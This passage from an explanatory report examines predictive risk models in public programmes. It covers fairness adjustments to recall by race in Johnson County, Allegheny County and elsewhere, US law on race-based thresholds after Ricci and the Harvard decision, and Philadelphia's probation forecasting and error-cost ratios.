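| El Salvador: support for students | Not returning to school next year | 10,000 | 25% | Students too old for their grade, and others |
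| DonorsChoose: help for classroom projects | Not reaching the target within four months | 1,000 | 24% | Poorer and richer schools |

The researchers treated all four programmes as assistive and compared recall. San Jose is the least obvious case because an inspection can cost a landlord money, but the inspections exist to protect tenants, who are left unprotected when the city overlooks a dangerous building.

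The researchers tested the method as an agency would have to use it, setting the number of places for each group from past data. They trained models on an early period and ranked the people in a second period, whose outcomes they already knew. They used that ranking to calculate how many places each group needed for equal recall. They then retrained the models, ranked the people in a third period and gave each group the number of places already calculated. They measured the results only on outcomes in the third period. They repeated the process with all three periods moved forward, which gave ten tests each for Johnson County and DonorsChoose, nine for San Jose and five for El Salvador.

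Before any adjustment, recall in Johnson County was about 50% higher for white people than for everyone else, and the gap in El Salvador reached 250%. In Johnson County, recall was 40% to 100% higher for white people than for Black people, depending on the period. Balancing brought the ratio of white to Black recall close to one. The ratio for Hispanic people also improved but varied more, probably because they made up only about 11% of the people ranked.

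Average precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four settings. One point is five people on the Johnson County list and 100 students on the Salvadoran list. The small size of these changes is more convincing than the researchers' finding that none was statistically significant, which is weak evidence because a comparison over five or ten periods could easily miss a real loss.

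More elaborate methods did no better. The researchers tried picking the best model for each group separately, but for a small group, the model that scored best on past data had often done so by chance. They also tried a published method that builds a fairness constraint into training, but its top 500 was no better balanced than an ordinary model's. Johnson County could not have solved the problem by choosing a fairer model either, because in the first test there, every candidate had a significant gap until the researchers adjusted the places.

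### Why the loss was small

As in Los Angeles, balancing only swaps people near the thresholds. If an agency selects everyone with at least a 50% probability of the outcome, the first person it removes and the first person it adds both have a probability of about 50%, so this swap loses almost no correct selections in expectation. Each further swap removes someone a little more likely to have the outcome and adds someone a little less likely. The expected number of correct selections lost is the number of swaps times the difference in average probability between the people removed and the people added.

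On a hypothetical list of 500 people, the agency might need 40 swaps, with probabilities rising from 50% to 54% among the people it removes and falling from 50% to 46% among those it adds. The averages are 52% and 48%, so the agency loses 40 × 0.04 = 1.6 correct selections, or 0.3 percentage points of precision. If it needed five times as many swaps and the probabilities kept changing at the same rate, the averages would be 60% and 40%, and it would lose 40 correct selections, or eight points, which is 25 times the loss from 40 swaps.

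Balancing therefore loses little accuracy when a few swaps close the gap and many people near the threshold have similar scores. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani suggest that short lists need fewer swaps. Near the top of a ranking, people with the outcome are common on both sides of the threshold, so each swap changes recall substantially. Further down, they are sparser, so the agency needs more swaps. Balancing could lose more accuracy if the model predicts much less well for one group, because the agency would have to go far down that group's ranking and select many people who would not have had the outcome.

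The researchers offer these explanations as hypotheses. Their results show little sign of a penalty for longer lists, since precision hardly changed at any list size they tried in Johnson County, and the San Jose list covered about one property in nine, compared with one person in 2,800 in Los Angeles. But none of these programmes could reach most of the people with the outcome, so the results may not hold for a programme that could.

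Precision can also stay the same while some people lose their places to others, because it measures only the share of places that go to people who have the outcome, regardless of who they are. In Johnson County, some white people who were going to return to jail would lose their places to Black or Hispanic people who were about equally likely to return.

### Johnson County's list of 100

Johnson County, next to Kansas City, is mostly suburban and has about 600,000 people. Its corrections director, Robert Sullivan, says the county's partnership with the University of Chicago's data science programme began in May 2016, when the county supplied records from its criminal justice system, ambulance service and mental health centre. The first model identified the 200 people most at risk of returning to jail. Bauman (2017), who worked on the model, says that number was based on how much outreach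 the county expected to manage. By the time of the trial, the county could handle outreach to 100 people a month.

*Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (Rodolfa, Yoder and colleagues, 2025) describes the later model and the trial. Seven of the twelve authors worked for the county. County staff matched the records by details such as name, date of birth and social security number, then removed identifying details before passing the data on. They also helped run the model to produce the outreach lists. The data eventually covered almost 1.5 million people and 9.5 million events.

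At any time, about 27,000 people had left the county jail within the past three years. The mental health centre wanted to reach those who lived in the county and had some history of mental health needs, which left about 8,000. The label was whether a person was booked into jail again within a year. It excluded bookings to serve a sentence for an earlier offence but included bookings for missing a court date, which interested county staff because many might be easy to prevent.

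The team compared models by their precision among the top 100. In the last test on past data, 82 of the 100 highest-ranked people had a new booking, compared with about 17% of everyone ranked. Ranking people by their number of bookings in the previous year would have found about 73, so the model's advantage over a simple rule was much smaller than in Los Angeles.

Still, the list included many people whom existing services were not going to reach soon. Of the 100 people with the highest risk in January 2019, only ten had any contact with the mental health centre in the following month.

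### What the field trial found

A model that predicts who will return to jail does not predict whom a phone call would help. The team initially suspected that the people at highest risk might need more than the outreach workers could offer, and that people at moderate risk would respond better. It therefore designed a trial that included both groups.

When an eligible person first appeared in the data, the team randomly assigned them to the outreach group or the control group. Each month the outreach workers received 100 names from the outreach group: 40 from near the very top of the ranking, 40 from the middle fifth and 20 from the bottom two fifths. The workers, who did not know which tier each person came from, telephoned first and then knocked on the door. The team drew up control lists by the same rules, and people on them could still use the county's existing services. The analysis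 counted everyone on an outreach list as treated, including those the workers never reached.

The paper gives two conflicting sample sizes. The text mentions 3,221 people, but the groups in the table add up to 1,523, with 784 in the outreach group and 739 in the control group. The smaller total is more plausible because two monthly lists of 100 people from May 2019 to January 2020 would have at most 1,800 places, and some people appeared twice. The margins of error for the highest-risk tier also fit the smaller number.

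That tier had 276 people in the outreach group and 232 in the control group. The table shows their outcomes over the following year. The 95% intervals come from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Control group | Effect of outreach | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used a county mental health service | 16% | +10.8 points | +3.9 to +17.7 | 0.002 |
| Entered a mental health centre programme | 10% | +4.5 points | −1.0 to +10.0 | 0.10 |
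| Had an ambulance call | 17% | −2.9 points | −9.2 to +3.4 | 0.37 |
| Arrested in one of the two largest cities | 24% | −6.0 points | −13.3 to +1.3 | 0.10 |
| Had a new jail booking | 51% | −3.7 points | −12.5 to +5.1 | 0.41 |
| Days in jail | 44.1 | −11.8 days | −25.1 to +1.5 | 0.08 |

The only clear result is that about one more person used a mental health service for every nine people on the list. For jail bookings, which the model was built around, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of twelve points to a rise of five. The paper stresses that the criminal justice results all point the same way, but arrests lead to bookings and bookings to days in jail, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among unrelated outcomes would be. The paper's abstract is too confident in listing impacts on ambulance dispatches and criminal justice involvement.

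In the two lower tiers, more people in the outreach group than in the control group used services, but the effects on arrests, bookings and days in jail were small and inconsistent. The authors conclude that outreach worked best for the people at highest risk. That may be right, but far fewer people in the lower tiers return to jail, so it would have been hard to detect any prevention there in a trial of this size.

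The pandemic made the trial's effects harder to measure. It overlapped with part of every participant's follow-up year, monthly bookings fell by about 40%, and letters replaced home visits. Among the highest-risk people, the estimated effect on bookings was a fall of 5.4 points for those who joined before October 2019 and 1.7 points for those who joined later, but both estimates are far too uncertain to show whether the effects differed. Among early entrants in the top two tiers, the estimated fall of 4.9 points in the ambulance outcome was statistically significant, though it was one of many comparisons.

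The model was also less accurate in the trial than on past data. In the highest-risk control group, 51% had a new booking, compared with 82% on past data. The pandemic probably explains part of the drop. The trial also excluded people for a year after they had appeared on two monthly lists, which probably lowered the figure further because the team had to move down the ranking. An agency that draws up a new list every month will probably see a similar drop.

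Rodolfa, Yoder and colleagues describe no equity adjustment in the trial and do not report its effects by race. They cite the 50% gap in recall from the earlier study and plan to correct it as they prepare the system for regular use. The county therefore knows that a balanced list would be about as accurate as an unbalanced one, and that outreach to people near the top of an unbalanced list gets more of them into care, but it has not tested outreach from a balanced list. The adjustment might also reduce accuracy more if the county later decided to focus on people at moderate risk, because the model ranked Black people less well than others in the middle and lower part of its range.

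The county also runs a separate outreach programme that does not use the model. Since 2017, staff have phoned residents leaving jail whose answers to an eight-question screening suggested severe mental illness. *Reducing Re-arrests through Light Touch Mental Health Outreach* (Batistich, Evans and Phillips, 2021) compared these residents with people who left the same jail but were ineligible because they lived in other counties. After the calls began, the share returning to jail within 60 days fell by 7.8 percentage points more among the county's residents than among the comparison group. Staff connected about a quarter of eligible people with care, and contacting them cost around $15 a person.

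This comparison assumes that residents and non-residents would otherwise have followed the same trend, a weaker basis than random assignment. But the result makes it more believable that a phone call can keep some people out of jail. The effect was larger among people with symptoms but no history of mental healthcare, a group that ranking by risk of reincarceration is not specifically meant to identify. People in the trial's control group could get these calls too, which may have made a benefit from the extra outreach harder to detect.

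### Allegheny County: choosing tenants for rental assistance

The human services department in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which uses another model to help screen child-abuse reports, had to decide how to share out money for tenants facing eviction. Tenants had to call a helpline or get a referral, prove they were eligible and join a waiting list, which the county worked through in order. Some lost their homes before they reached the front.

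Vajiac, Frey and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance*, spent months with the department deciding what the model should do. They defined need as using homelessness services within the next 12 months. Each month the model ranked everyone with a recent eviction case who was not already homeless, whether or not they had asked for help, and selected 100, the number the department could assist. This definition of need misses people who sleep in a car or on a friend's sofa. The researchers consider this a modest problem in Allegheny County, where a one-day count found 83% of homeless people in shelters and a 12-month period always includes a winter.

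The table compares one of the two best models with simpler ways of choosing 100 people. The last column covers people who became homeless without having applied for or received help.

| Way of choosing 100 tenants | Precision | Recall | Found among those who never applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| Longest wait since the court allowed the eviction | 3% | 3% | not given |
| Most recently homeless | 15% | 17% | 23% |
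| Model | 20% | 22% | 28% |

The second row only approximates the existing waiting list. The past records also reflect the help that tenants received. If rental assistance kept someone housed, that person counts as a wrong selection, which makes any method that picked them look worse than it was.

About 75 people in each monthly group became homeless within a year, and about 50 of them had never applied. The model would have found 14 of those 50, and the simple rule of choosing the people who had been homeless most recently would have found 11 or 12. Most of the improvement comes from searching all the eviction cases instead of waiting for tenants to call, and the county could get much of it by sorting a spreadsheet of those cases by how recently each tenant was homeless.

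Vajiac and colleagues decided that recall should be higher for Black people than for white people, because Black people make up 14% of the county's population but made up 60% of the tenants who became homeless. This goal is much like the proportional option in Los Angeles. Their two best models had ratios of Black to white recall of 1.34 and 1.14 without separate thresholds, and the team counted both as meeting the goal. If everyone else who became homeless was white, about two thirds of the tenants correctly selected by the first model would be Black. The team set no upper limit on the ratio and does not say who in the county agreed to the rule.

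Recall for women was about 0.9 times recall for men. The authors write that this difference needs further consideration, yet in their abstract they call the system fair and equitable across race and gender.

The model's results differed much more by past homelessness than by race or gender, the groups they had chosen to compare. The model found 55% of the people who became homeless again, but only 4% of those who became homeless for the first time, who were about half of all cases. In one month's group, more than 80% of the tenants who received assistance under the existing process had never been homeless. Replacing the waiting list with the model would therefore move most of the money from tenants who had never been homeless to tenants who had. Officials might well want that change, but a comparison by race and gender would not reveal it.

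The team also checked the model on live data, partly because they had already caught a serious error. Early models relied heavily on whether a person's age was missing from the records. Other services filled in the age when they met someone, so a recorded age sometimes meant that the person had sought help after the date of the prediction. To rule out such leaks, the team drew up a list of 100 people in September 2022 without changing the county's decisions. Within a year, 22 of them had used homelessness services, in line with the 20% on past data. Seventeen of the 22 had neither requested nor received rental assistance.

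### What has happened since in Allegheny County

The live check confirmed that the list was accurate, but the model did not lead to anyone on it receiving help. There is good evidence that rental assistance can work. Vajiac and colleagues note that people in Chicago who called a helpline on a day when money was available were 76% less likely to become homeless in the next six months than people who called when it had run out. However, this evidence comes from people who called for help, and most of the tenants the model was meant to find do not call.

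Vajiac and colleagues were planning a randomised trial to settle the question, but they were uneasy about refusing money to eligible applicants and considered using days when funds ran out, as in Chicago. Neither they nor the county seems to have published any trial results.

The county went on to run a pilot, according to Data-Smart City Solutions' *Data-Driven Models for Eviction Prevention*. Katy Collins, the department's chief analytics officer, reported that many of the people who received assistance were still housed. Without a comparison group, this is weak evidence that the assistance worked, since about 98% of tenants facing eviction do not use homelessness services within a year anyway. Erin Dalton, the department's director, said that people at very high risk probably need more than money, but that the pilot suggested families with children can often stay housed with financial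 help alone. The department is now refining the model to find the people who would benefit most, who may not be those at highest risk.

Risk may be a better guide when the help is subsidised housing. Allegheny County has since built a separate model that predicts which people entering a shelter will stay for a long time. Most residents leave on their own within weeks, so giving one of them a subsidised home prevents few nights in a shelter. The county estimates that housing the people at highest risk would prevent about 2.4 times as many shelter days per home as housing the average resident. Díaz, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Reducing Homelessness in Allegheny County*, argue that this helps explain why homelessness in the United States kept rising while the supply of subsidised housing nearly doubled.

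Los Angeles County has a similar prevention programme. LAist reported that people who enrolled were less likely to have a mental health crisis or end up in jail, but the researchers could not tell whether the programme was the cause, because people who were easier to enrol already had a lower risk of these problems. The researchers are running a randomised trial that should finish in 2027.

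## United States law on using race to set thresholds

The tests on past data from Los Angeles and Johnson County suggest that an agency can balance recall across racial groups while losing few correct selections. Its attorney must still decide whether the law permits the adjustment. In the worked example of the Los Angeles method, the threshold was 0.90 for group A and 0.78 for group B, so a person with a score of 0.85 would get a place if they belonged to group B but not if they belonged to group A. If the groups are racial, the agency treats two people with the same score differently because of their race.

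Kim (2022), in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, found no case law that directly addresses fairness adjustments to predictive models, so attorneys have to reason from cases about promotions and university admissions. Under those cases, setting thresholds by race was already legally doubtful when the Los Angeles team described it in 2020, and it is harder to defend now.

### The rules that apply to an agency

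Disparate treatment means intentionally treating someone less favourably because of a protected trait such as race. Disparate impact is the disproportionate harm that a neutral-looking practice does to one group, whether or not anyone intended it.

The Equal Protection Clause binds every government agency and forbids only intentional discrimination. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 extends much the same ban to any programme that receives federal money. Title VII of the same act covers employers and also prohibits some practices with a disparate impact. Title VII does not govern a list of people to help, because such a list is not a hiring decision, but lawyers look to Title VII cases for general principles.

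When a government classifies people by race, courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the classification is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. The test is the same whichever race gains or loses. In Los Angeles, equalizing recall on a list of 150 would have moved places from Black people to Hispanic people, and a Black person who lost a place could have sued on the same terms as a white person.

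Courts are less suspicious of distinctions based on traits other than race. The Los Angeles audit pointed to a larger gap by age than by race, and thresholds that varied by age would have to meet a much lower constitutional standard.

### The argument from the New Haven firefighters

*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a U.S. Supreme Court decision, is the case most often raised against racial thresholds. In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion. Among candidates for lieutenant, 58% of white candidates passed, compared with 32% of Black and 20% of Hispanic candidates, and the ten people eligible for immediate promotion were all white. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. White and Hispanic firefighters who had done well on the exams sued, and the Court ruled for them 5–4.

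The majority reasoned that the city had rejected the results because of race, so good intentions alone could not make the decision lawful. An employer may take such a step only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The gap in pass rates was not enough, because the city would have been liable only if the exam was unrelated to the job or if the city had refused an equally valid alternative that disadvantaged fewer minority candidates. The Court added that since Title VII bars employers from adjusting test scores by race, they also may not take the larger step of discarding a test for racial reasons.

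A group-specific threshold looks much like the adjustment that Title VII bars. Lowering group B's threshold from 0.90 to 0.78 has the same effect as adding 0.12 to the score of everyone in B. Rodolfa and colleagues cite a suggestion by Kroll and colleagues that *Ricci* might prohibit any such adjustment to a finished model. Title VII's ban on adjusting scores applies only to employment tests, but the Court's point about motive is harder to limit to employment. An audit that finds unequal recall shows only a statistical disparity, which was not enough to justify New Haven's decision in *Ricci*.

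Kim and several other scholars reply that the harm in *Ricci* came from withdrawing something people had already earned. The firefighters had studied for months for an exam that the city had promised to use. Frank Ricci, who has dyslexia, spent more than $1,000 to buy the materials and pay a neighbour to read them onto tape. By contrast, nobody studies for a place on a prosecutor's list, and future candidates have no right to last year's selection rule. The Court wrote that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to be fair to people of every race. It also described without criticism how the exam's designers had deliberately oversampled minority firefighters when researching the job.

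The reply works well for an agency that wants to replace its model or improve its data. It is weaker for a threshold that depends on race, because the agency applies that rule to individuals every time it draws up a list, no matter how early it adopted the rule. Kim partly agrees. She thinks that selecting a fixed percentage of the top scorers in each racial group is probably unlawful, and that using race mechanically to reach numerical goals would probably trigger strict scrutiny.

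The Los Angeles method is especially vulnerable to legal challenge because it uses past data to calculate a number of places for each racial group. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected a similar arrangement, in which a California medical school reserved 16 of 100 places for disadvantaged minority groups. The agency could argue that it bases its numbers on recorded need rather than a preferred racial mix. This difference is real, but it matters mainly as a justification after a court has decided to apply strict scrutiny.

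### What the Harvard decision changed

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Those policies governed future admissions and did not take away exam results that applicants had already earned. The decision therefore weakens any defence of a race-based rule that rests only on the rule applying to future decisions.

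The Court's objections also fit racial thresholds well. In the extract in *American Constitutionalism*, the majority writes that admissions programmes "may never use race as a stereotype or negative" and must end at some point. When a list has a fixed number of places, giving a place to one group takes it from another, so race counts against somebody. An equal-recall rule also has no built-in end date, although an agency could commit to dropping it once the gap closes. The majority also criticised the universities' racial categories as imprecise. The Los Angeles records combined race and ethnicity in one field and had an unknown entry for some people, so the office would have had to decide which threshold applied to them.

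Thresholds might meet one of the Court's requirements better than the universities did, because the Court wanted aims that judges could measure, and a gap in recall is easy to measure. But Ho and Xiang (2020) had already warned in *Affirmative Algorithms* that the admissions cases demanded individual consideration and barred formal numerical weights for race, whatever their purpose. Specifying exactly how race is used therefore makes the use easier for a court to review but also makes it look like a quota.

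Ho and Xiang saw a possible legal basis in cases about government contracts, which allow an agency to use race to remedy its own past discrimination. The Los Angeles City Attorney's Office would have needed evidence of discrimination by the city, such as in its charging decisions. General disparities in criminal justice would not have been enough, because the Supreme Court does not accept "societal discrimination" as a justification. Kim doubts that many agencies could rely on these cases, because proof of past discriminatory intent is hard to find and gathering it would expose an agency to lawsuits. The proportional option in Los Angeles would have been the harder one to defend, since it was designed to bring the groups' rates of return closer together.

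Part of Kim's argument still holds after the Harvard decision, which concerned classifying individuals by race. She distinguishes that from merely being aware of race when designing a policy. Her bolder proposal is to let a model use race as an input when the same fact has different predictive value in different groups. Unstable housing, for example, might predict risk less well for Black defendants than for white defendants. She proposed this a year before the decision, and it now looks much riskier legally.

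Whether a programme is assistive matters less in law than it did in the choice of metric, because affirmative-action lawsuits are typically about giving out a scarce benefit by race.

### Federal and state rules in late 2026

President Trump's Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. It directed agencies to make enforcing that liability a low priority and directed the Attorney General to begin repealing the Title VI regulations that impose it. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so the disparate-impact provision in Title VII remains law.

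On 10 December 2025, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rescinding Portions of Department of Justice Title VI Regulations* (2025) deleted the department's ban on methods that have a discriminatory effect. It also deleted a clause that allowed recipients of the department's money to take affirmative action and required recipients that had discriminated in the past to do so. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) removed disparate-impact liability from its own Title VI regulations in June.

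These changes remove two arguments for a racial threshold, though they do not directly prohibit one. An agency can no longer cite the affirmative-action clause in the Justice Department's rules. It also can no longer plausibly say that it adjusted its thresholds to avoid disparate-impact liability under those rules, a defence like the one *Ricci* left open to employers. That defence was already weak, because private plaintiffs had been unable to sue under the regulations since 2001 and the department describes its own enforcement since then as "minimal and sporadic".

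Agencies can still measure recall by race. Bent (2020) points out in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal* that every measure of group fairness requires knowing who belongs to which group, so a ban on collecting racial data would have made this measurement impossible. The Justice Department instead kept a rule that recipients should have racial data on who benefits from their programmes. It also treats such data as possible evidence of intentional discrimination, so an agency that finds a large racial gap should record how it investigated the cause.

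Federal guidance on AI contains little about thresholds. In its April 2025 memorandum M-25-21, the Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it and to monitor it afterwards. The memorandum does not bind cities or counties or prescribe a fairness metric.

Many states, however, have disparate-impact laws of their own, according to Potomac Law's *Disparate Impact Under Fire*. The Illinois Civil Rights Act of 2003, for example, forbids state and local government to use methods that have the effect of discriminating by race. The executive order directs the Attorney General to look for grounds on which federal law might override such state laws.

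*Trump's Executive Order*, from the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, argues that the order fundamentally misunderstands the law. If this criticism is right, agencies have a duty to avoid unnecessary disparities, but that duty does not permit them to sort people by race. When the Supreme Court upheld disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, it told courts to prefer race-neutral remedies. An agency subject to a strict state law would therefore do best to look for a remedy that satisfies both that law and the federal Constitution.

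### Ways to narrow the gap without racial thresholds

Several options in the table select people without using their race, but none of those can guarantee equal recall.

| Option | Uses a person's race to select them | Can equalise recall on past data |
|---|---|---|
| Racial thresholds, same list size | Yes | Yes, nearly exactly |
| Longer list, extra places allotted by race | Yes | Yes, nearly exactly |
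| Longer list, one threshold | No | Only by chance |
| Fairest of several equally accurate models | No | Only if such a model exists |
| Different label | No | Only by chance |
| Separate thresholds by neighbourhood | No | Partly, where neighbourhoods are segregated |

An agency that builds hundreds of models will often find several that are about equally accurate but select different people. In Los Angeles, many candidate models had a precision of 70% to 80% among the 150 people they ranked highest. The agency can compare the models' recall by race on past data and adopt the one with the most balanced recall, which then scores everyone by the same rule. Kim argues that a person this model does not select has no claim to the result another model would have given, since no single model is the correct one. Even removing one person from the training data can change someone else's result.

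Rodolfa and colleagues object that choosing a fairer but less accurate model makes the same trade-off as setting thresholds by race but hides it, because somebody loses a place that the more accurate model would have given them. This is a fair ethical objection, but it is weaker when the models are equally accurate, and courts may well care about the difference in method. The larger practical problem is that a balanced model may not exist, as in the first Johnson County test.

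*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that businesses should have to search for less discriminatory algorithms, and that the Harvard decision does not rule this out. The argument offers public agencies only limited reassurance, because it rests partly on the point that the Equal Protection Clause does not directly bind private companies.

The chosen model may also use other facts as a stand-in for race. Fagan (2025) considers race-neutral variables lawful even when they correlate with race, but suggests that lawmakers could cap how strongly they act as proxies. If a team searched thousands of models until one reproduced the list that racial thresholds would have given, a court might see little difference between using that model and using the thresholds. Kim advises having a substantive reason for each choice, such as dropping a variable because the records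 behind it are unreliable. Choosing the model before seeing a live list would also be safer, since New Haven's mistake was to reject results after seeing who had won.

Changing the label is probably the safest option in law, and Kim clearly treats it as permitted. Her example is a model, studied by Obermeyer and colleagues, that chose patients for extra medical care. The model predicted spending, which was lower for Black patients than for equally ill white patients, so it selected too few Black patients. A version that predicted chronic illness was about as accurate and had a much smaller racial disparity. In Los Angeles, the case records contained no measure of unmet need to replace new bookings as the label. A new label also changes who counts as missed, so recall may still be unequal.

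Enlarging the programme does not remove the legal problem if the extra places are allotted by race, as they were in the Los Angeles options for 218 or 228 people. Nobody on the original list would lose a place, but the person ranked 151st could still lose out to someone with a lower score from another group, and would have much the same complaint as before. The office can avoid this problem only by extending the whole list down to a single lower threshold. The next people in the ranking may come from any group, so doing this could narrow or widen the gap.

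An agency can also widen the pool it searches, as the Allegheny County researchers did with eviction cases. In an employment case, a federal appeals court held that facing more competitors in a wider pool is not a legal injury.

Thresholds by neighbourhood would come closest to the effect of racial thresholds. Texas admits students from the top tenth of each high school's class to its public universities, and because many of its schools are segregated, this increases the number of Black and Hispanic students. The Supreme Court raised no apparent objection to that plan when it reviewed the University of Texas's admissions in 2016. *New Avenues for Diversity After Students for Fair Admissions* makes a similar case for using economic disadvantage in admissions, arguing that this would cost universities more but carry far fewer legal risks. A city could likewise take the highest-ranked people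 in each police division. This would do little for Hispanic people in mixed neighbourhoods, and a court could still ask whether the city had drawn the boundaries to reach a racial target. The city would have a stronger legal position if it had chosen the areas for another reason, such as a shortage of treatment places nearby.

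## Philadelphia: probation managers decide how much worse one error is than the other

Philadelphia's Adult Probation and Parole Department used a model to decide how closely to supervise people serving sentences in the community. A high score therefore placed a burden on the person, whereas the programmes in Los Angeles, Johnson County and Allegheny County chose people for help. While the Los Angeles attorneys had to decide how errors should be distributed across racial groups, Philadelphia's managers focused on the earlier question of how much worse it is to miss a future serious offender than to supervise someone too closely.

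In the mid-2000s, Philadelphia's probation department supervised about 50,000 people, and most officers had 150 to 200 each. A typical person reported once a month for 10 to 15 minutes, whatever their record. Yet in 2006, people under the department's supervision made up more than 22% of those arrested for murder in the city. In 2005, the department's leaders had asked the University of Pennsylvania for a way to identify the few people who were dangerous.

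### Ten to one

The first model predicted only whether someone would be charged with murder or attempted murder within two years. Berk, Sherman and colleagues (2009) report in *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees* that only 1.1% of people faced such a charge. A standard regression on 30,000 past cases picked out two people and was right about one. Finding more of the people who would be charged meant wrongly selecting many others, so the researchers asked the managers how many wrong selections they would accept.

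The managers considered it very serious to miss a future killer. Wrongly selecting someone was "not seen as especially troubling", because the person would get closer supervision and more services, which might be a good idea anyway. When the researchers pushed for a number, the managers broadly agreed that a missed case was about ten times worse.

The researchers built this ratio into a random forest, a collection of several hundred decision trees. Each tree starts with a random sample of past cases and splits it repeatedly, for instance by age and then by number of earlier gun convictions, until the cases in each branch mostly had the same outcome. At each split, the software considers only a few randomly chosen variables, so the trees differ. A new case follows one path down each tree to a predicted outcome, and the most common prediction becomes the forecast.

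An analyst can make one kind of error less common by changing how often each kind of case is sampled. Suppose a branch of a tree holds 100 past cases, 20 of which led to a serious offence, so the tree votes "no". If the analyst draws serious cases five times as often as the others, the branch holds the equivalent of 100 serious cases and 80 others, and the tree votes "yes". In general, if the analyst draws serious cases *c* times as often, the tree votes "yes" wherever their true share of the branch is above 1/(1 + *c*). This is the usual threshold when missing a serious case is considered *c* times as bad as a false alarm. For a ratio of ten, the threshold is about 9%.

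Real random forests follow this rule only roughly, so Berk and colleagues adjusted the samples by trial and error. They stopped at 1,764 false positives and 185 false negatives, a ratio of 9.5. Ratios from 7 to 12 changed the results too little for any official to object, which suggests that officials meant "ten" more as "a lot worse" than as an exact number.

### Categories sized by staffing

The department then wanted a forecast for every new case, and it wanted the top category to include other serious crimes. Barnes and Hyatt (2012), in *Classifying Adult Probationers by Forecasting Future Offending*, describe the three models that followed. Each put a case into one of three categories according to what it predicted for the next two years:

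- High risk: at least one charge for murder, attempted murder, aggravated assault, robbery or a sexual crime.
- Moderate risk: new charges, but only for less serious offences.
- Low risk: no new charges.

Managers spent weeks reviewing caseloads and staffing before deciding how large each risk category could be. They could handle at most about 15% of cases as high risk and another 25% to 30% as moderate. The remaining 55% to 60% would get the lightest supervision.

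Because of these limits, who counted as a serious offender depended partly on how many officers the department employed. The managers insisted on more false positives than false negatives, which is possible only if the model selects more people than actually have the outcome. The share of cases with a serious offence therefore had to be well under 15%. It was 9.7% with a two-year window. A five-year window would have pushed it past 15%, and adding burglary and simple assault might have done so too.

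The managers again began with a ratio of ten, but this time it selected too many people. In the murder model, the same ratio had selected only about 6% of people because the outcome was so rare. With a base rate near 10%, it selects far more. If a model missed 3,000 of the 11,580 serious cases in the later data and made ten wrong selections for each one it missed, it would rate about a third of all cases high risk. Barnes gave a similar figure when he described these meetings in Ritter's *Predicting Recidivism Risk* (2013). He said practitioners would look at a draft model and say they could not have 35% of the caseload on high-risk supervision. After several more drafts, the ratio came down to a level the department could staff.

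### The third model

The third model went into use in November 2011. The table compares its forecasts with what happened in the 119,935 past cases used to build it.

| Forecast | Serious offence | Lesser offence only | No new offence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 7,112 | 4,553 | 7,147 | 18,812 |
| Moderate risk | 2,248 | 23,000 | 14,867 | 40,115 |
| Low risk | 2,220 | 9,601 | 49,187 | 61,008 |
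| Total | 11,580 | 37,154 | 71,201 | 119,935 |

The model classified 79,299 cases correctly, or 66.1%. Calling everybody low risk would have been right 59.4% of the time, but every error would have been the kind the managers feared most. The high-risk category had 11,700 false positives and 4,468 false negatives, a ratio of 2.6. Precision was 37.8% and recall 61.4%. The model put about half of the serious offenders it missed in the low-risk category, where officers would see them least.

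These figures probably overstate the models' accuracy. Barnes and Hyatt tested each tree on cases left out of its own sample, but the 119,988 cases in the data came from only 71,976 people, so a tree could be trained on one of a person's cases and tested on another with nearly the same history and often the same later charges. On 15,088 cases from 2001, none of which had been used to build the models, the third model's precision was 20.9% and its recall 35.0%. It was right 57.8% of the time, less often than if it had called everyone low risk (63.2%). Barnes and Hyatt suggest that the 2001 cases were slightly different. Repeated cases seem a likelier explanation for much of the drop, because the two larger models, which had more room to memorise individual histories, both lost accuracy on the 2001 cases, while the much smaller second model did not.

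### How the ratio changed

The 2001 cases also allow a fair comparison of the three models.

| | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| In use from | March 2009 | April 2010 | November 2011 |
| Forecast high risk | 12.0% | 13.5% | 14.9% |
| Forecast low risk | 67.2% | 64.9% | 58.8% |
| High-risk precision | 22.3% | 21.5% | 20.9% |
| High-risk recall | 29.9% | 32.4% | 35.0% |
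| False positives per false negative | 1.49 | 1.75 | 2.03 |

After the early drop from ten, the ratio gradually rose again with each new model. The managers had found that they could handle more high-risk forecasts than they expected. Many of the forecasts were for people already on high-risk supervision because of another case, and on any given day slightly under half of the people in the high-risk caseload were in jail and needed little of an officer's time.

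Lighter supervision for the low-risk group also freed up staff. The department took on 28% more cases with 15% fewer employees, which its chief said would have been impossible without the forecasts. Officers often disagreed with individual forecasts, typically because they knew of a conviction in another county that the model's data did not include. The leadership told them to follow the forecasts, with a few exceptions. For example, a person with any history of sexual offending could not stay in the low-risk group.

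### Error counts and error costs

The ratio of 2.6 compares numbers of errors, but Barnes and Hyatt treat it as a statement of values, saying that the department "deemed" each false negative slightly more than two and a half times as bad as a false positive. The relative weight the department gives the two errors determines whether to select one more person. The ratio of counts is calculated from all the errors, and it depends on how common the outcome is and how good the model is. The third model produced 2.6 false positives per false negative on one set of cases and 2.0 on another, although the managers had not changed how they weighted the errors.

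The 2001 cases show that the managers almost certainly considered missing a serious offender more than 2.6 times as bad as a wrong selection. The third model's high-risk category contained 472 people who went on to commit a serious offence and 1,781 who did not, or 3.8 wrong selections for each right one. If a miss were only 2.6 times as bad, the department would have done better on these cases with no high-risk category.

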